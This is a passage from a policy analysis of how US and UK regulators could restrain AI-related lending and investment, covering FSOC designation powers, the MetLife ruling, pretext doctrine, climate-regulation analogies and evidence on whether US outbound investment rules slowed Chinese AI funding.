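Congress anticipated that risk could build up outside banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve must then set standards for the company's capital, borrowing, liquidity, risk management and concentration of lending.

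FSOC must first show that the company is eligible, which means that at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets come from or relate to financial activities. A large private lender that finances data centers would probably qualify. An AI developer that earns its money from subscriptions would not, even if it had borrowed heavily, and neither would a cloud company that mainly sells computing.

The act then lets FSOC designate the company if it finds that serious financial distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States", or that the company's size, activities or connections to other firms could pose such a threat. In either case, FSOC must consider factors including how much the company has borrowed, how far it relies on short-term funding, how important it is as a source of credit, and whether another agency already regulates it.

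FSOC can also recommend that existing regulators tighten their rules for an activity, such as bank lending to private funds that finance data centers. It must first determine that the activity could create or increase the risk of serious credit, liquidity or other problems spreading through financial firms and markets. The regulator must then adopt the recommended standards or explain in writing why it won't. This lets FSOC address a practice that many firms share, but only if the regulator agrees.

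#### What MetLife's case shows about proof

FSOC spent more than a year examining MetLife, a large insurance company, met its representatives 12 times and received over 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014 it voted 9–1 to designate the company, and MetLife sued.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer agreed that MetLife was eligible for designation but canceled it. She reviewed only whether FSOC had acted arbitrarily, a standard that usually favors the government.

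One problem was that FSOC had assumed MetLife would fall into financial distress and examined what would follow, without assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC argued that the act did not require it to estimate how likely distress was, but it had promised in its published guidance to consider a company's vulnerability. Collyer ruled that FSOC could not abandon that promise without acknowledging and explaining the change.

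FSOC had also failed to project the losses. For example, it noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses", but it did not calculate how much they would lose, which institutions would be in trouble, or how this would damage the economy. It had also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which MetLife's creditors could keep if the company failed to pay. FSOC argued that selling the collateral might push down prices and hurt other investors, but it did not estimate that effect either.

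In AI lending too, losses could be much smaller than exposure. Suppose a private lender owes banks $40 billion, backed by data center loans that would still be worth $32 billion in a severe slump. The banks' exposure is $40 billion, but their direct loss would be about $8 billion, or 1 percent of their capital if they had $800 billion between them. FSOC would need to explain why a loss of that size would cause a crisis, perhaps because a few banks held most of the debt or because forced sales would ruin other lenders.

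Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which estimated the cost in billions of dollars. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power plants, *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which held that an agency could not call regulation "appropriate" while ignoring its cost.

Designation is still possible after the ruling. Two of the court's reasons were that FSOC had departed from its own guidance, which FSOC could have rewritten openly. FSOC also relied only on the distress ground, so the case did not test a designation based on a company's size and connections. FSOC appealed but settled in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, and no appeals court decided whether Collyer was right about the designation.

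#### A higher bar

In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) proposed new guidance on designating companies. FSOC would estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, according to the U.S. Treasury. The company would first get an "off-ramp", a chance to avoid designation.

FSOC would normally try to address a risky activity through existing regulators before considering any single firm. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) predicts that the proposal will reduce the threat of designation, partly because the proposal raises the standard for what counts as a threat to financial stability. The guidance that applied to MetLife required potential "significant damage" to the economy. According to KPMG's *Financial stability nonbank determination proposed interpretive guidance*, the new test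 is whether the economy could be "severely damaged".

The proposal would also have FSOC consider, for the first time, "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when it looks for risks to stability, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). This could work against limits on AI lending, because officials who believe that AI investment drives growth might treat such limits as impediments.

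### The Bank of England's approach

Britain gives more direct power to a single body, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The FPC is legally responsible for identifying and reducing risks to the financial system as a whole, so it can act without first identifying an unsafe bank or a dangerous firm. It sets an extra capital buffer for banks' British lending, which it can raise in good times and lower in bad ones. It can also order regulators to increase capital requirements for certain sectors, including commercial property.

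The FPC might therefore be able to act on some data center loans without another agency's agreement. A loan secured on the building would fit the property category more easily than one secured on the chips inside it. For lending outside its listed powers, the FPC can make recommendations, and Britain's financial regulators must either follow them or explain why they have not.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can order changes only at nonbanks it has designated, and only through the Federal Reserve. For everything else, it has to persuade other agencies to act. Both FSOC and the Federal Reserve need a financial reason to act. A finding that an AI model could help someone build a weapon would not by itself show that the loan that funded the model was risky.

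### What have officials said about AI debt?

American officials began to discuss AI borrowing more openly in late 2025. Federal Reserve Governor Philip Jefferson said that AI firms might be using more debt to pay for computing and staff, and that losses could grow if opinion turned against AI. Treasury Today quoted him as saying, "I will watch this developing trend closely." His colleague Lisa Cook worried about financing that companies keep off their balance sheets, though she did not consider private credit a risk in itself.

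The minutes of the Federal Reserve's January 2026 meeting mentioned high technology valuations and rising debt. *Fed minutes expose a blind spot* (Kumar, 2026) reported that, according to the minutes, the financing of AI infrastructure in "opaque private markets" "warranted monitoring". Opacity matters because supervisors need to know who holds the debt before they can produce the kind of loss estimates Collyer asked for.

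Four Democratic senators wanted FSOC to go further. In a letter of 22 January 2026, they asked for an investigation, arguing that AI companies were turning to "complex and opaque debt markets" to finance more capacity than near-term demand seemed to justify (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation into AI Debt Risks*, they put the industry's infrastructure spending at nearly $3 trillion by 2028. The senators warned that if the borrowers could not pay, losses could spread between financial institutions and cause a wider crisis.

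Two months later, FSOC's members heard a briefing that covered the implications of growing AI investment and recent developments in private credit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The council's own AI program instead brings together financial firms, technology companies and regulators to discuss how finance can use AI, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* page. The roundtables also cover AI's implications for financial stability, but the stated aim is to find valuable uses and spread them safely.

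Watching a trend, holding a briefing and opening an investigation do not limit any loan, but they could supply evidence for a later limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, sees the growth of private credit, a trillion-dollar market for loans made outside banks, as a sign that regulators have burdened banks too heavily, Banking Dive reports. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, pointed out that some of these lenders are highly indebted and closely tied to banks.

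Both views fit what happened after 2013. Bessent's view supports relaxing bank rules so that lending returns to institutions regulators can monitor. A regulator who agreed with him would be unlikely to start by raising the capital charge on AI loans. Gruenberg's view supports closer supervision of the nonbanks, or at least of the banks that lend to them.

In the record of its March 2026 meeting, Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) described stress in private markets after sharp moves in some technology share prices, but judged the banking system resilient. According to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* (2026), the committee also discussed the growing systemic risk of advanced AI in financial services.

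That concern is about the technology itself, whereas the American warnings were about debt, valuations and losses. But it relates to the use of AI within finance, and the capital tools are poorly suited to addressing it, because requiring banks to hold more capital against data center loans would not stop a bank from relying on a faulty model.

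## Is a security restriction on firmer legal ground than a stability one?

A ban on investing in Chinese AI companies is mostly on firmer legal ground than a stability restriction, because Congress has passed a statute that lets Treasury restrict these investments for national security and explicitly covers AI. No comparable statute requires bank regulators to limit AI lending. They don't need one if loans to data centers endanger banks, because keeping banks sound is already their job. But they are on weak legal ground if they use the same powers to slow AI itself.

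| Point | Security-based restraint (Outbound program) | Stability-based restraint (bank regulators and FSOC) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose named in law | National security and foreign policy | Sound banks and a stable financial system |
| Finding the agency must make | That its rules are reasonably needed for national security; no separate finding for each deal | That a practice, a type of loan or a company could cause financial harm; the standard depends on the power |
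| Whose money | Americans' investments in companies tied to countries of concern | Lending by American banks and by nonbanks that FSOC has designated |
| Is AI the target? | Yes, the statute lists AI systems | No, AI loans matter only as a source of losses |
| When it ends | 18 December 2032, unless Treasury lifts a ban sooner or Congress extends the act | No fixed date; regulators can withdraw it |
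| Who can challenge it | Investors, by suing over the rules or contesting a penalty | Banks and designated companies; borrowers would find it harder |

The findings that regulators must make differ more than they appear to in the table. Treasury does not have to prove that a particular Chinese lab helps the army, only that the lab fits the definitions in its rules. After the MetLife ruling, FSOC needs something close to an estimate of losses before it designates a company. But a supervisor who criticizes a single bank may need much less. The legal scholar Skinner (2024) writes that Federal Reserve supervisors have no legal duty to present evidence when they decide that something poses a "financial stability" risk.

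A borrower is in a weaker position than a bank to challenge a capital rule in court, because the rule applies to the lender. A data center developer that sued would first have to show that the rule had injured it, for example by leading its bank to raise the interest rate on its loan.

A ban that came directly from the president would be the hardest for investors to challenge in court. *CFIUS and Judicial Oversight in the Era of Executive Overreach* (Takiguchi, 2026) describes two barriers to court review when a president blocks an incoming investment. The Supreme Court does not allow claims against the president under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make decisions, and the CFIUS statute has a clause that makes the president's decision final. Congress gave authority over the outbound rules to the Treasury secretary instead and included no such clause. The COINS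 Act separately lets the president sanction Chinese defense and surveillance companies, so the first barrier could apply to those sanctions.

### Three test cases

Suppose Treasury bars the California fund from buying 5 percent of an AI lab in Shanghai, whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The measure fits the law on every point in the table. The fund could argue that Treasury had miscounted the operations, but it would probably fail if it argued that the lab only makes tutoring software, because the compute threshold applies whatever the model is for.

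Arguments about the facts can still succeed. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark Capital, an American venture capital firm, in Manus after the startup moved to Singapore. If the Shanghai lab had also moved there, Treasury's legal position would have been much weaker.

In the second case, a bank supervisor raises the capital requirement for loans to American data centers because the borrowers may default together. Suppose a bank has made 20 such loans of $1 billion each, and each has a 5 percent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, five or more loans will default only about 0.3 percent of the time. But all 20 borrowers may depend on demand for AI. In the extreme case, either all of them default or none do, and the chance that all default is 5 percent.

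The bank should expect one default on average whether the loans default independently or together. But if it has enough capital to survive at most four defaults, it is about 19 times as likely to fail when they default together. This is an ordinary reason to require more capital, and a supervisor could give the same reason for loans to 20 hotels on one stretch of coast.

In the third case, the supervisor fears that the models the data centers will train could help someone build a biological weapon, and she isn't much worried about defaults. She hopes that more expensive credit will delay the models. She raises the capital requirement by the same amount as in the second case, so the effect on the developer's interest rate is the same.

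If she gave her reason openly, she would probably lose in court, because Congress gave bank regulators power over unsafe banking, not unsafe models. The court might also rule against her under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance. Three justices applied that doctrine in the US Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

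The case is hard because she would more likely give the financial reason, which may well be true, since AI loans can default together whatever she thinks about weapons. Her order could use the same words and figures as the order in the second case, and it would make the banks safer by the same amount. A judge comparing the two orders could not tell which supervisor was pursuing a goal that Congress never gave her.

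She might also turn her fear into a financial argument. If a dangerous model led Congress to restrict training, data centers could lose their tenants and fail to repay their loans. Regulators worry about a similar "transition risk" from climate change, where new environmental laws could reduce the value of oil and coal companies and cause losses at the banks that lend to them. A supervisor may properly consider such a risk, but she would have to estimate how likely the new law was and how much the banks would lose, and those estimates might not support the increase she wanted.

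### When is a stated reason a pretext?

The main precedent on pretext (a stated reason that is not the real one) is the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The secretary of commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

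The Court first considered the decision on its merits and found it reasonable. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, but the evidence was uncertain and the law left the choice to the secretary. If the Court had looked only at his explanation and the evidence for it, he would have won.

It then looked at how he had reached the decision. The case had produced more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which showed that:

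- The secretary began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale".
- Commerce officials tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office at the Department of Justice, and failed.
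- The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after the secretary contacted the attorney general himself.
- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that requested the data, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting it.

The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation, the only one the secretary had given, "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department. It did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful, so the secretary could in principle have tried again with a genuine reason.

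Under the ruling, an official may take office with a policy in mind, look for support and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. A court may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones. It normally looks only at the official record, and it needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior to look beyond it.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, thought even this went too far. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought pretext could matter only in the very rare case where the stated reason played no part in the decision. He expected opponents of almost any controversial policy to accuse officials of hiding their motives and to demand their internal papers.

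The ruling suggests that a mixed motive is probably lawful for the supervisor in the third case. If she believes that data center loans endanger banks and also hopes to delay dangerous models, she can cite the first reason and leave out the second. Her decision is legally vulnerable if she set out to slow AI, asked her staff to find a financial justification, and never believed it, though someone would still have to find evidence of this.

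Treasury could face the same accusation. It might ban an investment to protect American AI companies from competition, or to have something to concede in talks with Beijing, while claiming national security as the reason. A court would probably be even more reluctant to question that explanation.

### How to tell a side effect from an aim

A regulator may welcome an effect that she has no power to pursue. For example, a supervisor may raise capital requirements to protect banks and also be glad that some data centers take longer to build as a result. If welcoming the delay made her action unlawful, officials with opinions about AI could not regulate AI lending.

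One way to separate the two is to ask whether she would have made the same rule if the data centers were only going to store personal photos. No one can observe the answer directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on it.

| Evidence | Points to protecting banks | Points to slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Staff found a problem with the loans and then considered remedies | Officials chose to restrict data centers and then looked for a financial reason |
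| Size of the increase | It follows from estimates of the banks' losses | It is much larger than the estimates support |
| Loans covered | All loans with similar financial risks | Only loans for training large models, though others are just as risky |
| Safe loans | A lower charge if a strong tenant has signed a long lease | The same charge however safe the loan |
| Lending by others | The regulator is satisfied once banks no longer bear the risk | The regulator tries to stop other lenders too, even if they pose no financial danger |
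| Later changes | The charge falls when the loans become safer | The charge stays because the models have become more capable |

The size of the increase may be the most useful of these, because outsiders can check it without access to internal communications. Suppose the agency's own loss estimates support a risk weight of 150 percent, but it sets the weight at 400 percent. On the earlier assumptions, the developer's interest rate would rise by 3.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, and the agency would have to explain the 2.6-point difference.

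Features of a rule that look suspicious can have innocent explanations. A rule might cover only training centers because their chips lose value faster than those in other data centers, which would make the loans riskier. The agency might also have set a high charge out of caution because it had little data. A convincing case would need several pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion.

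The photo test is also stricter than the law. Suppose the financial danger was real but modest, and the supervisor would not have acted on it if she hadn't also feared the models. She fails the photo test because protecting the banks was not enough reason for her to act. She would probably still win under the census ruling, because the financial reason was genuine.

### An analogy from climate policy

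Legal scholars have argued for years about whether bank regulators may use their powers against climate change. Their arguments apply to AI only by analogy, but the disputed measures are very similar. Some proposals would raise capital requirements for loans to polluting companies, and others would cap how many such loans a bank could hold.

In *Central Banks and Climate Change*, Skinner argues that the Federal Reserve has fairly limited legal authority to address climate change directly, however important the problem is. She discusses capital charges meant to deter banks from lending to "climate-unfriendly" businesses, which resemble the third case but target carbon instead of AI models. She accepts that climate change can cause losses at banks, and she sees a role for ordinary supervision and research.

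The economist Kupiec (2024) made the charge of pretext more bluntly in testimony to a House committee. He called new climate standards for banks an effort to carry out "industrial policy" with powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. As evidence, he noted that the international bodies behind the standards had acknowledged that no data showed climate risks causing outsized losses at banks.

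Others think existing powers go further. The law professor Jeremy Kress argues in *Banking's Climate Conundrum* (2022) that American banks are unusually exposed to climate change, partly because of a little-known provision in their capital rules, and that the country must act quickly to protect them. *A "Green New Fed"*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the Federal Reserve's existing legal powers could allow it to act. The Roosevelt Institute (2022), a progressive think tank, considers supervision of banks' safety and soundness flexible enough to guard against such emerging risks.

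These writers disagree less than they seem to. Kress and the Roosevelt Institute defend measures that protect banks from climate losses, while Skinner and Kupiec object to measures that use banks to limit climate change. Most of them could probably accept the second case, but they would argue about how often a regulator who claims to be in it is really in the third.

Zaring and Zhang (2023) offer a framework for comparing new objectives with the Federal Reserve's mandates and apply it to climate stress tests and green bond purchases. The framework separates how important a goal is from who has the power to pursue it. This distinction also matters for AI, because someone can believe that advanced models threaten millions of lives and still think that a bank supervisor is the wrong person to stop them.

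Kupiec's objection carries less weight against AI lending rules. He complained that climate losses might or might not arrive over the coming century, long after most of today's loans have ended. A collapse in AI spending could come within the life of a data center loan. Because AI lending has a short history, regulators will have to estimate the danger with little data, but that doesn't show the danger is invented.

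In an article on the same debate, Demekas argues that models of climate risk are not reliable enough to set capital requirements, and that these requirements would barely affect the move to clean energy. If the same holds for AI, the third supervisor would stretch her legal powers to little effect. It would also be hard to show that she had stretched them, because rough estimates would let her choose a figure near the top of a wide range and defend it as caution.

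There is also an economic argument for a division of labor. Oehmke and Opp (2025), in *Green Capital Requirements*, use a mathematical model to show that bank regulators serve society best by considering only financial risk, provided that the government taxes carbon at the right level. For AI, the equivalent condition would be that the government already controlled dangerous training directly. Without such controls, a bank supervisor might say that she is acting because nobody else has, but a gap in AI law would not give her the legal power to fill it.

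Politics has settled the American climate dispute for now. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC jointly withdrew their principles on climate risk for large banks on 16 October 2025, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its researchers thought the principles went well beyond the Federal Reserve's mandate. Under a new administration, regulators could also withdraw guidance on AI loans.

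### Does clear authority make a restriction legitimate?

Supporters of the security route can point out that elected legislators made the main choices. Congress put AI systems on the list of technologies, gave the power to Treasury and stated the purpose. Voters who dislike the policy therefore know who is responsible for it, and investors can check Treasury's rules against the act.

A bank supervisor who tried to slow AI would have no such backing. She would be deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety and who should bear the loss, though no voter elected her to do that. Raising capital requirements to delay AI would also set an awkward precedent, because a later regulator could cut them to speed AI up, even if that weakened the banks.

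Congress left more undecided than this argument implies. HSF Kramer describes the act as more of a framework than a detailed prescription. The statement of purpose appears in a "sense of Congress" section, which expresses lawmakers' opinion and generally isn't binding.

Treasury can also stretch the idea of national security. When it wrote Part 850, it described its approach as narrowly scoped "to avoid unintended impacts in broader sectors" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). HSF Kramer expected the new rules to specify which technologies within each broad category the bans would cover, but Treasury has proposed a flat ban for AI. This may show how much power Congress gave Treasury, not how far Treasury has stretched the idea, because the act lists AI systems without qualification. The proposed ban on biotechnology is better evidence of stretching, because Congress did not name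 that field.

The emergency powers behind Part 850 are even looser. The US Supreme Court noted in the tariff case that a president may use them against a foreign threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. A president could therefore describe successful Chinese competition in AI as an economic threat, without mentioning weapons.

Courts may do little to check this. In the census case, the US Supreme Court pointed to a law that let the director of central intelligence dismiss employees whenever he thought it "advisable", which gave judges no real standard to apply. The COINS Act gives judges a clearer standard, since Treasury's technical limits must be "reasonably needed" for national security. But judges know little about what a Chinese lab's model could do for an army, and they will often accept the government's word. Treasury's strong position in court comes partly from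 that deference, so it is poor evidence that a particular ban is justified.

Clear legal authority also doesn't show that a measure works. Even if Congress explicitly authorizes an investment ban, the Shanghai lab can still raise the same money in Abu Dhabi and work just as fast.

Bank regulators also have a clear mandate when the danger really is financial. If a slump in AI would bankrupt several large banks, the regulators' authority to make them hold more capital is at least as firm as Treasury's authority to ban investment in a Shanghai company that makes cancer drugs.

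## Has the program slowed Chinese AI?

There is no good evidence that the Outbound program has slowed Chinese AI. American investment in Chinese startups has fallen sharply, but much of the drop came before Biden signed the order in August 2023. Chinese developers have since raised large sums elsewhere, and the leading ones probably lack chips more than money.

Judging whether the program has worked involves three separate questions: whether American investment fell, whether developers had less money, and whether their research slowed. The evidence is thinner for each question than for the one before it. Less American investment would not by itself mean that the program had worked. If a Shanghai fund replaces an American one in a startup's funding round, the startup has as much money as before. If nobody replaces the American fund, the startup might cut its advertising and keep all its researchers.

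### American investment before the program

Crunchbase, a commercial database of startup funding, lists 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 percent of the $110 billion Chinese AI companies raised in total.

The $40.2 billion includes money from every investor in those deals. If an American fund put $10 million into a $200 million round, the full $200 million counts. The American share of the money was therefore lower than 37 percent, possibly much lower.

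Deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with $37 million for other deals. About 91 percent of the deals with an American investor were venture capital investments, the kind most likely to come with advice and introductions. But most Chinese AI companies raised money without American investors, and 92 percent of the deals without an American investor involved only Chinese investors.

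### When did American money leave?

American venture investment across all Chinese industries peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018 and fell below $4 billion in 2019, Park reported in *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*, citing research by Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations. By early 2025 Americans supplied less than 2 percent of Chinese startups' funding, down from over 20 percent in 2017 and 2018, according to Dealroom data published by China Innovation Watch.

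Some investors left shortly before the order. Osawa found in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* that American capital had stopped flowing into Chinese venture capital and private equity funds. Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm, had decided that same week to split off its Chinese business.

The best figures for AI alone come from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, give these totals:

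| Year | Venture investment in Chinese AI | The US program |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | Not yet announced |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | Not yet announced |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | Biden signs the order in August |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | Treasury publishes Part 850 in November |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | Part 850 takes effect in January |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | Part 850 in force |

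Investment fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, with nearly three-quarters of that fall coming by the end of 2022. After 2023 it recovered a little, then fell by only 5 percent in the first year of Part 850. In the first three and a half months of 2026, Chinese AI companies raised almost as much as in all of 2025.

Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9 to 10 percent of total deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021. Their share fell to 3.7 percent in 2023 but recovered to 7.1 percent in 2025, when the American rules were already in force. It jumped to 21.6 percent in early 2026, but only about eight deals had a foreign investor, so one or two very large rounds could explain the increase. The figures count investors from any foreign country, so the recovery may not have involved American investors.

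PitchBook's peak of 10 percent for all foreign investors is far below Crunchbase's 37 percent for Americans alone. The two companies presumably define AI, foreign investors and venture deals differently. Joining the two series would produce an apparent collapse in 2021, mostly because of the switch between databases.

### Was the program the cause?

China's whole venture capital market was in trouble before the program existed. Science Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* attributes the trouble to Beijing's regulatory crackdown on technology companies, weak growth at home, and the American trade and technology war. Ma (2024), in *China’s startup scene is dead as investors pull out*, described a collapse in both the number of new companies and the money Chinese venture firms could raise. The slump continued in 2025, when the value of venture deals in China fell by around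 30 percent in the first eleven months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Declines YoY During Jan-Nov ’25 But Deal Volume Surges* (2025).

The program may have added to this. When Biden signed the order, analysts expected it to worsen the slump and seriously hurt Chinese startups, according to Toh's *US investment curbs deal ‘major blow’ to Chinese startups*. Investors could also see restrictions coming, because Congress had been arguing about them for years. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* reports that some spun off their Chinese operations after lawmakers raised security concerns. Part of the decline before August 2023 may therefore have come from the political pressure that produced the program, even though no rule yet applied.

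Tng and George found that AI's share of Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 19.6 percent in 2025. If the program had sharply reduced investment in AI, AI should have lost ground to industries the rules don't cover. The rise is weak evidence of a small effect, however, because investors everywhere were rushing into AI at the time. AI's share of venture capital worldwide doubled to 61 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. AI's share in China might have risen further without the American rules, though the OECD attributes the flatter trend there largely to growing investment in energy, raw materials and vehicles.

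### What do 100 reports tell us?

The U.S. Department of the Treasury received roughly 100 reports in about 21 months, or just under five a month. These include investments in semiconductors, so the number for AI is smaller. There are no earlier figures for comparison because investors did not have to report these deals before 2025.

The number of reports does not measure how many deals the program stopped. A fund has nothing to report if it drops a prohibited investment or decides that a legal one isn't worth the lawyers' fees.

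The number of reports doesn't measure hidden deals either. A hundred reports might cover nearly all the reportable deals or a fifth of them. Treasury has been monitoring for unreported or potentially prohibited investments, which is how it caught Amidi, but it has not estimated how many it misses.

Even the number of legal deals is unclear, because one investment can produce more than one report. Two American funds in the same round may each have to file, and a single fund may report a convertible note and later its conversion into shares. If the number of reports doubled next year, the cause could be more investment, better compliance, or more Chinese models passing the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. Under the proposed ban, reports about AI developers would nearly disappear even if some Americans kept investing.

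### How could someone measure the effect?

No published study appears to compare American-backed Chinese AI startups with others before and after August 2023. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because American investors were leaving other Chinese industries too. A better study would include startups in industries the program does not cover.

Here is how that would work with invented figures for the average amount a startup raised in the two years before and after the order:

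| Type of startup | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with American investors | $20 million | $12 million | −$8 million |
| AI, without American investors | $15 million | $10 million | −$5 million |
| Other industries, with American investors | $18 million | $12 million | −$6 million |
| Other industries, without American investors | $14 million | $10 million | −$4 million |

The American-backed AI startups lost $8 million each. But other AI startups lost $5 million, so at most $3 million of the loss has to do with having American investors. In industries outside the program, American-backed startups also did worse than their neighbors, by $2 million. Subtracting that leaves $1 million, an eighth of the original drop, as the estimated effect of the program:

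(−8 − (−5)) − (−6 − (−4)) = −1

This comparison, which economists call a triple difference, removes the effects of both the general slump and Americans' general retreat from China, provided that nothing else affected American-backed AI startups in particular. That condition is doubtful because export controls on chips tightened during the same period, and American investors may have picked the startups that needed the most chips.

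The program can also affect the comparison group. If a state fund rescues an American-backed startup instead of backing a purely Chinese one, the purely Chinese startup loses money because of the program. The two groups then look more alike, and the study understates the damage. Researchers would also need to test more than one starting date, since investors could have reacted to the 2023 order, the 2024 final rule, or rumors of either.

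Funding is easy to measure, but to find out whether research slowed, a study would also have to track the startups' hiring, publications, computing power and model performance. Chinese startups keep much of this secret, and too few of them build large models to produce reliable statistics.

*Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which governments restrict foreign investment in their own startups. It concludes that the effects spread well beyond the foreign investors a rule targets, to domestic venture firms and startups. This supports the worry about comparison groups.

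*Coming to the Rescue*, a study of venture capital during the US-China trade war, found that Chinese government funds kept investing at the same rate through the shocks. They gave extra follow-on money to the technology startups most exposed to the trade war. Startups also responded to the shocks with more patents where government funds had a stronger presence. If the same thing happened after August 2023, the program may have hurt Chinese AI startups less than one would expect from the loss of American investors.

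How much American investors helped Chinese AI companies before the limits is also uncertain. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a survey of earlier research, cites a 2013 finding that foreign venture capitalists did not raise a Chinese company's overall chance of success. The finding is evidence against Biden's argument about intangible benefits, but it covers companies from before the current AI industry existed.

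### Who replaced the Americans?

#### The Chinese state

Government-linked investors joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to Tng and George. China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that the guidance funds Arnold described to Congress put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Figures for private investment exclude this money, which averages about $8 billion a year.

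State money may be worse for a startup than private money, so a startup that replaces all its American funding with state money could still be worse off. The same survey that casts doubt on the value of foreign investors reports that backing from a wholly government-owned fund manager seems to make a venture less likely to succeed. An official who has to answer for losses may prefer safe projects, and a local government may care more about local jobs than about the best research.

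#### Large technology companies

Alibaba and Tencent invested more than $46 billion in Chinese startups between 2008 and 2017. They and their rivals also pay for AI out of their own profits, and American investors have little influence over that spending. The investment company Capital Group estimates that large Chinese technology firms will raise their capital spending from $57 billion in 2025 to $118 billion in 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

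For comparison, all the Chinese AI deals with a foreign investor in 2025 were worth about $750 million (7.1 percent of $10.5 billion). Even if Americans had supplied all of that money and the program had blocked it, the loss would have equaled 1.3 percent of what the large firms spent. Not all of the firms' spending goes to AI, and little of it reaches startups. But a ban on venture investment can do little to cut off funding for developers that belong to companies this large.

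#### Hong Kong listings

In January 2026 the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days, raising a combined $2.4 billion. Tng and George attribute the rush partly to faster approvals in Hong Kong and to political pressure that steered Chinese companies away from American exchanges.

Once the shares trade, Americans can generally buy them under the exception for public securities. An American fund can now buy shares in Zhipu, also called Z.ai, through a broker, even though the United States put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military, as KrASIA reports. Buying a private stake after the blacklisting would almost certainly have broken the rules. Treasury's proposal would still allow Americans to buy the shares because it does not cover stock purchases, according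 to the Associated Press.

Someone who buys a share from another investor gives the company no new money. The purchase still helps indirectly, because a strong share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Buyers like this also let early backers sell their shares and fund the next startup. The exception therefore fits the program's concern with advice and contacts better than it fits the goal of cutting off funds.

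#### Other countries

Chinese startups raised $6.6 billion from abroad in the first eight months of 2025, a little over 10 percent of their funding, KrASIA reports. In 2018 the share was about half. This suggests that other foreign investors did not fully replace the Americans who left. Some may have shared the Americans' worries about Beijing's policies, and others may want to stay on good terms with Washington.

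If allied governments had similar rules, the gap would be harder to fill. In testimony to a congressional commission, the researcher Luong (2024) recommended working with allies to track venture capital and private equity investment in Chinese AI companies, a smaller step than banning such investment. Congress later told Treasury to encourage allies to adopt controls like those of the US.

The US and its trading partners still seem some way from aligning their rules. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use clauses in recent trade deals to press those partners to match its investment screening and export controls. One reason is that American drug companies may lose access to Chinese research that European rivals remain free to buy. An American ban on AI investment that Europe doesn't share has a similar weakness, because Chinese startups can look for European funding instead.

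### The Manus case

The Chinese-founded startup Manus has tested both US and Chinese controls. It makes an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. A month later it raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million, in a round led by the California venture firm Benchmark.

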